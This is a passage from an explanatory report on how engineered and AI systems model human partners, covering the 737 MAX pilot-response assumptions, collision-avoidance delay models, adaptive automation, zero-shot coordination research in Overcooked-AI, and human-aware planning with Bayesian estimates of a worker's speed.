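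The reviewers found no studies that supported the guidance. They pointed out that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight isn't expecting one. In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed.

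Boeing tested the MCAS failure with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabilizer's movement, not the sensor fault that might cause it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavy. They got none of the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off.

### What the crews faced

Three crews faced the real failure. Each time, the left angle-of-attack sensor read much higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off around takeoff. Other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. MCAS began to push the nose down only after the crew had retracted the flaps, when they already had several problems to deal with.

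The first of the three crews, flying a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, landed safely. They countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew the rest of the way with manual trim.

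A different crew flew the same aircraft on its next flight, on October 29, 2018, with the same fault. They countered MCAS's first nose-down movements and extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

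Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a faulty sensor and instructing pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same kind of failure. The first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds after it ended. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder picked up two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had turned the system back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

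The four-second allowance was clearly too short for the Ethiopian captain's first reaction, but lengthening it would not have fixed the assumption. Both accident crews countered MCAS repeatedly, but they struggled to work out which of several procedures applied while the cockpit was full of warnings. Response time is a poor measure of that difficulty because a pilot can react quickly to the wrong problem.

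Trained crews can also respond differently to a fault. Two Lion Air crews had the same fault in the same aircraft, and only one turned off the electric trim. Two flights are too few to show how much of this difference was skill and how much was luck. Clint Balog, an expert on human performance in aviation, told the Daily Herald that some pilots stay focused under an almost unlimited number of warnings. He thought better testing could help account for differences in skill and experience.

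The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said Boeing should reassess the MAX, considering every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as Boeing had assumed. Makers of other airliners should do the same, and the FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem. The FAA should also develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it should set standards for cockpit diagnostic tools that show a crew which action matters most, and then require airliners to have them.

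The NTSB wanted a better description of the standard pilot and a cockpit that depended less on that description being right. Neither change would give each pilot a separate model.

### Certification rules since the accidents

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress called for an expert review of the assumptions manufacturers make about pilots, followed by regulations. Once those regulations are out, the FAA may not certify a new airliner with 30 or more seats unless its manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about pilot response times, backed by test data, analysis or other technical validation. The Act also requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their evaluations.

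The FAA's general rule on safety assessments, in force since September 26, 2024, deals mainly with failures that nobody notices until a second one occurs. The FAA says the rule addresses four NTSB recommendations, all made before the MAX accidents. The agency says it is still working on the part of the 2020 Act that covers safety assessments.

The accompanying guidance, AC 25.1309-1B, which the FAA issued in August 2024 and lists as active, covers the crew's role in more detail. A manufacturer may still count on the crew to deal with a failure if the task needs no exceptional skill or strength and if service experience and human factors evaluations support the assumption. The manufacturer has to consider how much information the crew gets, how complicated the action is and how long pilots take to respond. It should also work out what happens if they respond late or not at all, and should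 not rely on them in place of sound design. The FAA does not yet consider it feasible to quantify crew errors, so a manufacturer has to judge whether a task is reasonable without estimating how often pilots will get it wrong.

Industry and European regulators have been working on methods for assessing pilot behavior. GAMA would still allow a standard response time, but wants manufacturers to validate it with representative pilots in realistic conditions, including surprise. EASA proposed a method for checking assumptions about crew behavior, including how pilots recognize and diagnose a failure, FlightGlobal reported. GAMA's Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group published a method for predicting crew errors in December 2024. A year later it published *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), a guide to choosing pilots for human factors tests.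 EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2*, a European standards group, has been drafting a document on human considerations in hazard assessments, with a target date of June 30, 2026.

Better methods need independent tests. During the MAX's recertification, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to a 2020 investigation by Senate Commerce Committee staff. A fixed number may be easier to audit than a model of each pilot, but that helps only if the audit is sound.

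### From a fixed delay to a distribution

Collision avoidance systems need a model of the pilot because they choose a maneuver and leave the pilot to fly it. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates how soon each could reach its closest point to the pilot's own aircraft. If another aircraft is getting near, TCAS first alerts the crew. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

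TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by projecting the aircraft's path for each and comparing how much vertical distance each would leave from the other aircraft. In both projections, the aircraft continues as before for five seconds, the standard allowance for the pilot's reaction, and then begins the maneuver. TCAS keeps tracking the other aircraft and can strengthen or reverse its advice, but each new projection also uses a fixed delay.

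Flying's *Training And Certification Advisory Circulars Revised* describes its successor, ACAS X, as more sophisticated and designed to reduce false alerts, with FAA guidance that covers a broader range of operators. Its designers divide an encounter into short steps, then assign probabilities to how the aircraft might move and penalties to collisions and to unnecessary or changing advice. A computer uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the point where the aircraft are closest, to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The calculation also treats the pilot's response as random. At each step, a pilot who has not yet followed the advice has some probability of starting to follow it.

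Suppose a pilot's chance of responding is 0.2 in each second, a round number used for illustration and not an ACAS X setting. The mean delay is 1/0.2, or 5 seconds, the same as the fixed delay in TCAS. The probability that the pilot has still not responded after n seconds is 0.8ⁿ, which is 32.8% after 5 seconds and 10.7% after 10. With a fixed 5-second delay, both probabilities would be zero.

Slow responses matter because the aircraft keeps moving before the pilot acts. If the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, each second of delay leaves the aircraft 25 feet lower, ignoring the time needed to reach that rate. A pilot who takes 10 seconds will be 125 feet lower than the fixed-delay model predicts. An optimizer that accounts for slow responses can favor advice that still works if the pilot is late, or give advice sooner when a false alert would do little enough harm.

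One weakness of the random model is that it has no memory, so a pilot who has done nothing for 10 seconds is as likely to respond in the next second as one who has just heard the alert. In reality, a pilot who has not responded for that long may be confused or busy with another emergency.

The model also still describes one standard pilot, though with a distribution of response times instead of a single number. Suppose half of all pilots respond after 2.5 seconds on average and the other half after 7.5, each following the same kind of random process. The overall mean is still 5 seconds, and 12.3% of pilots have not responded after 10 seconds, close to the 10.7% in the single-pilot model. But that share is 0.6% in the quick half and 23.9% in the slow half. A designer who checked only the overall rate would think the model was nearly right, although it greatly understates the risk for the slow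 half. Detecting this requires records for each pilot, or at least a separate test of slow responders.

Measurements from real flights could improve either kind of model. According to MITRE, a US research organization, designers of avionics and flight procedures rely on estimates or rules of thumb about pilots. Performance can be measured in simulators, but they lack the pressure of a real emergency. MITRE's researchers have used five years of airline and FAA data from 30 million flights to develop measures and models of pilot performance.

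### Adjusting to workload

The same pilot can be alert at one moment and swamped at the next. *Adaptive automation* measures a person's workload, takes over tasks when they have too much to do, and hands tasks back when they have too little, since people also perform poorly when underloaded.

Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020) tested such a system in *SAHRTA*, using a simulation in which participants supervised a remotely piloted aircraft. Participants had to keep a marker on target with a joystick, reset lights and gauges, manage fuel tanks, and answer radio calls. The four tasks were on separate screens, and participants had to walk between them.

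Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, neural networks used the last 30 seconds of data to estimate five kinds of workload: cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech. Another network used the three latest sets of estimates to predict how well the person would perform a minute later, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction fell below 0.70, or three overall estimates in a row showed overload, the system took over the tasks the person was not working on. It handed tasks back if the prediction rose above 0.85 or three overall estimates in a row showed underload. Waiting for three estimates helped keep the system from switching back and forth, which can add to workload.

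The system could also change how it communicated. For example, it could replace a sound with a visual alert when someone was talking, or let a person change a radio frequency by voice instead of walking over to the controls.

Of the eighteen participants, ten worked without any adaptation. The other eight spent half the session with both kinds of adaptation and half with only one. The table gives the results for the periods of overload.

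| | Overall score | Lights and gauges reset in time | Time fuel was in range | Radio response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.56 | 60% | 68% | 9.8 s |
| Automating tasks | 0.77 | 85% | 93% | 5.1 s |
| Changing communication | 0.72 | 76% | 99% | 4.4 s |
| Both | 0.66 | 75% | 61% | 3.5 s |

People did better overall with every kind of adaptation than with none. On a scale from 6 to 30, they rated their workload during overload at 15.2 with adaptation and 18.7 without it. Using both kinds of adaptation at once was worse than using either alone on most measures, and it left the fuel tanks out of range more often than no adaptation did.

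The overall scores are not fully comparable, because each one averages only the tasks the participant was doing and leaves out any that the system had taken over. The fairest comparison is between no adaptation and changing communication alone, because the set of tasks was the same in both. The score rose from 0.56 to 0.72. The gain might be smaller in a real system, since the experiment had no speech recognition. The software detected that a participant was speaking and assumed that they had named the right radio and frequency. The groups were also small, the participants' mean age was about 25, and seven of them were graduate students in robotics.

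Adaptive automation relaxes the standard-person assumption only by allowing a person's state to change over time. Heard and colleagues chose thresholds based on performance in earlier experiments and used the same ones for everyone, so two people with the same estimated workload would get the same help, even if one could cope with much more.

This trial can't show whether workload estimates transfer from one person to another. Among the ten people without adaptation, the average estimate was 9.8 in the underload periods, 28.7 under normal load and 44.0 in overload, on a scale from 0 to 62. Within each level, the estimates had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points. The averages are well separated, but the spread mixes differences between people with changes from moment to moment, and the trial did not measure accuracy for each person. People differ in resting heart rate and in how they speak,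 so a network could easily overestimate the workload of someone with a naturally fast pulse. A proper test would train the networks on everyone except one person, measure their accuracy on that person, and repeat this for each participant.

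## Training with many simulated partners

A fixed description of the user can't fit everyone, and records of each person take time to collect. Many machine learning researchers try to avoid needing either by training an AI with many varied simulated partners. Their goal is *zero-shot coordination*, the ability to work well with a partner the AI has never worked with before.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Overcooked-AI, the cooking simulation in which Yang and colleagues tested their near-optimal starting point. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use it. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid, and five such kitchens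 have become standard. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At each time step, a cook can move one square, stay put, or use whatever is in front of them.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily get in each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is closer to different equipment, so some divisions of labor are much better than others |
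| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to circle the kitchen in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and deliver a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them around it, but this is not obvious |

### Why self-play leads to private conventions

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. The method produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but cooperative games often have several equally good ways to share the work, and self-play settles on one more or less by chance. In Coordination Ring, both cooks can go clockwise or both can go counterclockwise. An agent always agrees with its copy, but if each direction is equally likely, two agents from separate training runs will go opposite ways half the time and block each other.

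Coordinating with unfamiliar partners quickly gets harder as the number of ways to divide a task grows. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which four agents start at the center of a grid and have to reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to destinations. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

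Self-play can produce conventions that no person would guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the card game Hanabi together and came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Self-play in effect teaches an agent a stricter version of the optimal-partner assumption, because the partner has to be good in exactly the same way as the agent.

### The first tests with people

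Carroll and colleagues measured how much this matters when the partner is human. They recorded pairs of people playing, with 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen, and split the recordings in half. They trained a model on each half to copy people's actions. They used one model as a practice partner for an AI and the other as the human proxy in the tests.

The researchers compared three trained agents and two planners. One trained agent came from self-play, and another came from population-based training, in which three agents practiced together and altered copies of the best replaced the worst. The third, the human-aware agent, learned by practicing with the first model of people. The joint planner worked out the best plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. The human-aware planner used a model of people to predict its partner's moves.

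With the proxy as their partner, the self-play and population-trained agents did far worse than with copies of themselves, and had trouble matching even an agent that imitated people. The human-aware agent beat both. The joint planner also did badly, largely, it seemed, because it assumed its partner would move without delay, while people play much more slowly. The human-aware planner did well when it had the proxy's exact model, but got stuck in loops with the other model. A slightly wrong partner model can therefore be worse than none if the planner relies on it completely.

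Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of the three trained agents. The human-aware agent scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than it had been with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games because the recording was broken or the person was mainly getting in the AI's way to see what it would do. When they included those games, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over population-based training remained significant. Real users also test the limits of new systems, so the analysis with all the games is worth taking seriously.

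Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting to the agent. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to stand elsewhere. The proxy could not learn to do this, which is one reason to be careful about testing agents with proxies.

They also raised the possibility that practicing with the model of people had helped only because the model was erratic, which prepared the agent for a wider range of situations, and not because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might do well without any human data. Later work has given both ideas some support.

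### Fictitious Co-Play

Training with many different simulated partners keeps an agent from relying on one convention, as it can in self-play. To do well with all of them, it has to watch what each partner does and respond. If the simulated partners are varied enough, a human stranger will resemble one of them or fall somewhere between them. This method therefore doesn't require recordings of people or a profile of the user.

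Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, applied this idea in a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random numbers that set each network's starting weights. Because the agents never trained together, they could develop different conventions.

The researchers kept three copies of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where the agent earned about half its final score, and one from the end of training. These represented partners of low, average and high skill. Saving them took almost no extra work, since training passed through those stages anyway.

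In the second stage, the researchers froze all 96 partners and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. The frozen partners couldn't adjust to the new agent, so it had to adjust to them. It had a memory of the game so far, which let it respond to how a partner had been playing. Its goal was to maximize the average

(1/N) Σ S(π, πᵢ)

Here π is the new agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), πᵢ is the policy of partner i, N is the number of partners, and S is the team's expected score. Because the formula averages over partners, training gives the agent little incentive to work well with unusual people. If one partner in 50 is very slow and scores are otherwise similar, an agent that fails completely with that partner loses only about 2% of its average score.

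Strouse and colleagues tested how much the half-trained and untrained partners helped by leaving them out of training. Agents trained with the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game with a human proxy, compared with 4.7 for agents trained without those partners. With untrained partners, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. The number of separate training runs mattered less. With the proxy, deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 runs to 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

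In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model of people. Participants also preferred it to each of the other agents, though the preference over the agent trained with a model of people was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). One participant noticed that some partners seemed to know to move around them, while others got "stuck" until the participant moved aside.

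The comparison with the human-data agent is less decisive than it looks, because that agent's practice partner was built from half of only five recorded games per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work better. They also warn that a more complex game could need an unrealistically large pool of partners.

### Partners with preferences and generated partners

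The partners in Fictitious Co-Play are all trained to score points. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a simulated kitchen where this causes a problem. Players could make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes were farther away, so every partner in the pool learned to make only onion soup. When a person who disliked onions started a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to it and made it worthless.

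Yu and colleagues gave each simulated partner its own hidden reward, a randomly weighted sum of events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. A partner with a large negative weight on onions will avoid them even if this lowers the team's score. The researchers trained each partner alongside an agent rewarded only for the team's score, discarded partners that behaved too much alike, and trained the final agent with the rest. When paired with models of people, scripted partners and real people, the final agent scored higher than its rivals, and participants rated it the most helpful.

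Some hidden reward can provably account for any fixed way of playing. This makes the method very general, but it means that the pool can represent a slow cook only as one who prefers to stand still.

Other methods vary the simulated partners in different ways. PECAN, which Xingzhou Lou and colleagues published in 2023, groups partners by skill level and trains the AI to recognize a partner's group. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh train partners to score badly with one another, which pushes them toward different conventions. In their user study, only this method beat 3.25, the average score of people playing with an expert human, and the evidence for that was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

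*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed set of simulated partners with a generator called GAMMA. A neural network compresses recordings of play into a short list of numbers that represents a partner's strategy. Choosing new numbers produces new partners, including some whose strategies fall between those in the recordings. The researchers can train the generator on simulated play and then adjust it with a small amount of human data, which makes the partners more like real people without requiring thousands of recorded games.

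It is not clear that these refinements have improved much on the original. Kang and colleagues retrained several methods and tested each with partners from separate runs of the same method. In three of the four kitchens where the methods differed most, Fictitious Co-Play beat four newer methods, including GAMMA, and lost only to Kang and colleagues' own method. In Counter Circuit, for instance, it scored 107 and GAMMA scored 74. But these partners were AIs, and a method that prepares an agent for human quirks may show no advantage in such a test.

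### Unfamiliar situations

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) revisited why self-play agents fail with new partners. They suspected that many failures came from unfamiliar situations rather than conflicting conventions. For example, a partner might put a plate on an unusual counter, and the agent would freeze because it had never encountered a plate there in training, even though it could do every step needed to finish the soup.

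To test this, they trained ten agents by self-play and had them play one another from time to time. They saved every tenth situation from those games and used these as starting points for more self-play. The agents never trained with one another, so they had no chance to agree on conventions and only became familiar with the kinds of messy situations that arise when strangers play together.

| Kitchen | Self-play agent with its copy | Self-play agent with a stranger | With a stranger, after practice from varied starting points |
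|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In two kitchens, scores with strangers were hardly lower than scores with copies. In the other three, the extra practice made up most of the loss. Coordination Ring is the least clear case because the extra practice also raised scores with copies, to 269, which was still 71 points higher than scores with strangers. Conflicting directions of travel may well explain part of that gap.

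This suggests another explanation for the success of Fictitious Co-Play. Untrained partners leave onions and plates all over the kitchen, so an agent that practices with them sees almost every situation. It may do well with people because of that exposure rather than because it has learned what beginners are like. One of Strouse and colleagues' results is consistent with this. After they removed the less-trained partners, varying the design of the remaining partners' networks raised deliveries with the proxy from 4.7 to 7.0, which recovered about two-fifths of the loss. However, some of those networks were small and may also have played less well.

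Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination and designed harder kitchens. Cooks see only part of the room, and sometimes only one of them can see which recipe to make. In some kitchens they have to work out a way of signaling during the game, and their only feedback is whether a delivery was right or wrong. Across six of these kitchens, self-play agents scored about 145 to 194 with copies of themselves. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged between 1 and 46 with partners they hadn't trained with, though their pool of partners was fairly small. No method the researchers tried did well in every kitchen, and they did not test any with people.

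### Three methods from 2026

State blocking, Kang and colleagues' method, creates variety by penalizing the partner for being near a chosen situation, such as standing in a particular spot. At each step, the researchers subtract α/(d + ε) from the partner's reward, where d is the distance between the current situation and the blocked one, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner still has to make soup, so it finds another way to do it. As training goes on, the method increasingly avoids blocking situations that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate.

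The main agent spends half its training with copies of itself and half with blocked partners. On the task with four destinations, it scored 957 with partners it had not trained with, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play. In Counter Circuit it scored 168. Removing the blocked partners from training lowered that score to 38, and removing the copies lowered it to 69.

Forty people played one-minute games with seven kinds of agent in all five kitchens. The state-blocking agent had the highest score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. The blocked partners it trained with are mostly competent cooks with odd habits who sometimes act randomly. The agent's success suggests that an agent can learn to work with people in this game without training with half-trained partners. But Kang and colleagues chose the penalty size and the number of blocked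 situations separately for each kitchen, which someone deploying an assistant in an unfamiliar workplace could not do.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, focus on how the agent responds. The upper level of their agent observes the partner and chooses one of five or six routines, and the lower level carries it out. Such agents tend to end up with several routines that do the same thing, so the researchers add a reward for making each routine's actions differ from the average across all routines.

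Of the 30 people who signed up for the study, 24 completed it. They played with the new agent and with HiPT, an earlier two-level agent. The new agent did better in every kitchen.

| Kitchen | HiPT | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 |

Ahmad and colleagues report an improvement of 22% to 47%, but the scores in their table imply 30% to 75%. The 75% gain, in Forced Coordination, is one of the smallest in points. The score rose from 20 to 35, and a soup is worth 20 points, so the gain is less than one extra soup per game. The study included only one rival agent, which Fictitious Co-Play had beaten in all five kitchens when the partner was a human proxy.

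Zhang and colleagues followed an earlier suggestion to train in many kitchens. They trained six partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play. A new agent then practiced with these partners in random kitchens. It also had to predict the state of the kitchen one step later, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do.

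Seventy-three people each played one game with each of six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored highest in both, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Four of the other five agents had trained in the same kitchen used for the test, while the new agent had not trained in it. The agents trained in a single kitchen failed when paired with AI partners in 100 other unfamiliar kitchens. This is probably the most useful of the three results for an assistant that will work in many places.

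The three studies did not test one another's methods, so they don't show which is best. Team scores are also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because a capable agent can raise the score by doing most of the cooking itself. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) therefore uses only kitchens where a good score requires teamwork. Short games leave little time to see whether a team improves. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people got better from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy. People with an AI partner kept about the same score, even though they tended to take over the deliveries.

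### Is a half-trained agent like a slow person?

Fictitious Co-Play picks its half-trained partners by score, which doesn't separate speed from ability. Suppose a fully trained sorter at the workbench works like Ana, taking a steady 40 seconds per part and getting 90% right, which makes 81 correct parts an hour. A sorter with half that score might take 40 seconds and get 45% right, or take 80 seconds and get 90% right. An assistant should have someone check the inaccurate sorter's bins, and should bring parts to the slow sorter half as often as to the inaccurate one.

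Half-trained agents in Overcooked are closer to the sorter who makes mistakes. They choose an action at every time step, as fully trained agents do, and their training doesn't give them a reaction time, so they score lower only because they choose worse actions.

People need time to react. Strouse and colleagues' one-minute games had 300 steps, or one every 0.2 seconds. Slowman, the slow extreme of the Model Human Processor, takes more than two steps to perceive, think and move once. Someone who needs a second to decide what to do will stand still for five steps. Human speed therefore still affects a game with fixed steps, but a slow response looks the same as a decision to wait.

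Agents can learn to cope with some of people's slowness. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely move, and that Fictitious Co-Play agents meet such partners in training while self-play agents do not. However, no partner in the training pool is designed to know exactly what to do next but take a second to start. If people in Overcooked fall short mainly in speed, as Yang and colleagues suggested, a fully trained agent whose actions arrive a few steps late would represent many of them better than a half-trained one. Such an agent would be easy to add to the pool.

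The recordings of people also leave out some slow and inexpert players. Carroll and colleagues discarded games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, and all three of the 2026 studies built their human proxies from their data. The live participants in the 2026 studies were a broader group, but the studies report average scores, which could hide an agent that does badly with the slowest few.

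Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that half-trained agents resemble inexpert people. They could tell from their Overcooked agent's internal activity, better than by chance, whether its simulated partner was a version from early, middle or late in training, and they could do so more reliably as the game went on. Unlike some Overcooked systems, the agent was not designed to estimate a partner's capabilities explicitly. It also adjusted its actions to the partner's level of training. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, leaving the partner to fill the other pot. With a less trained partner, it walked to the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

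The researchers then applied the same classification to the games with people. The players it labeled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, but the labels matched experience only loosely. Experience is also a rough guide to ability and an even rougher one to speed, and the study did not compare the labels with people's reaction times or error rates. The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that skilled players are easier to predict, which would make the agent's partner model least accurate for the weakest players. However, good predictions may also have helped the team score.

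## Estimating each person's speed and abilities

An agent trained with many simulated partners may adjust to Ben during a shift, but when the shift ends it has no record of what he can do. If Ben moves to a new task the next day, the agent has to start again. An agent could instead keep a model of Ben, revise it as he works, and use it for every task he does.

### Why a joint plan needs a model of the person

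Planning software looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. When a robot works alone, its designers know which actions it can perform. A joint plan also includes actions by a person, so it is feasible only if that person can carry them out. If the plan has Ben lifting a crate that is too heavy for him, it fails at that step. *Human-aware planning*, a branch of robotics, therefore gives the planner a model of the person.

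*AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from search and rescue. A heavy object blocks the entrance to a hallway that a rescuer wants to search. Because the robot has a model of what the rescuer can lift, it interrupts its own work to move the object. A robot that assumed the rescuer was as strong as itself would have carried on and left the rescuer stuck, while one that assumed people can't lift anything would keep stopping to move things they could easily move themselves.

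Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University distinguishes the *human model*, which covers what the person can do, believes and intends, from the *human mental model*, which covers what the person expects the robot to do. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue that an AI agent needs at least a rough version of both.

The mental model helps a robot choose plans that people can understand. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues have the robot minimize the cost of its plan plus a weighted penalty for differing from the plan the person expects. If a robot is asked to darken a room, breaking the light bulbs might have the lowest cost, but the penalty would favor using the blinds or the light switch. The assistant needs the human model, though, to predict whether Ben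 will finish a part.

Rachid Alami's group in Toulouse has developed human-aware planners since 2006. The early ones treated the person as a cooperative worker whom the planner could fully control. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, extend a later framework, HATP/EHDA, in which the robot can predict and influence the person but can't give orders. The planner stores the same kinds of information about the robot and the person:

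- **Actions**, each with preconditions (what must be true before it can happen) and effects.
- **Beliefs** about the current situation, which may be false in the person's case.
- **A task network**, which breaks a task such as cooking pasta into smaller tasks until only single actions remain.
- **Triggers**, which describe reactions to events.

The planner has the robot and the person take turns and builds a tree of what could happen. At each of the person's turns, the tree has one branch for each action they might choose. Every branch of a finished plan has to complete the task, so the plan works whichever action the person chooses.

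A planner that tracks the robot's and the person's beliefs separately can anticipate misunderstandings. If the robot salts the pasta while the person is in another room, the person will return believing it is unsalted and might salt it again. The planner adds a remark to correct this false belief only if it would affect the task. In *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024), the planner also tracks what the person thinks the robot may have done in their absence. If the robot has put a cube in an opaque box, it can tell the person, wait for them to ask, or leave another cube until they return and put it in the right box while they watch.

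These planners represent capabilities much more simply than beliefs. The person's model either includes an action or leaves it out, and the action's effects are fixed, so no branch of the tree has Ben trying to sort a part and getting it wrong. An engineer, whom Favier and colleagues call the "domain modeler", must also write the capabilities into the model. That may be practical for a robot that helps one person at home, but in a factory with changing staff, somebody would have to assess every new worker or give them all the same model, which returns to the uniform-partner assumption. Chakraborti and colleagues call acquiring models of people perhaps the hardest challenge in this kind of teamwork.

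An AI can also learn what people are good at from their past decisions. *Learning to Collaborate* (Jie, 2025) gives each human expert and AI model a list of numbers, then adjusts the lists until they show whose judgment to weigh most heavily on each kind of question. This requires many decisions with known right answers, and the learned numbers have no plain meaning, so a supervisor could not use them to see what a particular person is good at.

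### Learning how fast Ben sorts

Speed is the easiest thing to learn about Ben, because the assistant can time him on every part he sorts. If it uses the lognormal model of response times, the assistant has to estimate the logarithm of his median time.

Before Ben starts, the assistant has data only on how long other people take. Suppose their typical median is 55 seconds, and the logarithms of their medians have a standard deviation of 0.3. About two-thirds of workers then have medians between 41 and 74 seconds. This distribution is the assistant's *prior*, its estimate before it has any data on Ben. One person's times also vary from part to part, here with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the logarithm. This is slightly more than the 0.3 used earlier, to allow for some parts being more awkward than others.

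Bayes' rule combines the prior with Ben's times in a weighted average:

m = (k m₀ + n x) / (k + n)

Here m is the new estimate of the logarithm of Ben's median time, m₀ is the prior estimate, n is the number of parts he has sorted, and x is the average logarithm of his times. The weight k is the variance between parts divided by the variance between people, or 0.4²/0.3², which is about 1.8, so the prior counts as much as 1.8 observed parts.

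Suppose Ben's times average 70 seconds on the logarithmic scale. His estimate rises from 55 seconds to 60 after one part, 64 after three and 67.5 after ten. By then, the range with a 95% probability of containing his true median has narrowed from 31–99 seconds to 54–85. If Ana's times average 40 seconds, ten parts bring her estimate down to 42. After about a quarter of an hour, both individual estimates are off by less than 3 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the uniform estimate of 55.

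A poor prior slows this down. The table shows the assistant's estimate of Ben's median time, in seconds, for four priors.

| Prior median | Spread between people | After 1 part | After 3 parts | After 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.3 | 60 | 64 | 67.5 |
| 55 | 0.1 | 56 | 57 | 60 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 32 | 34 | 42 |

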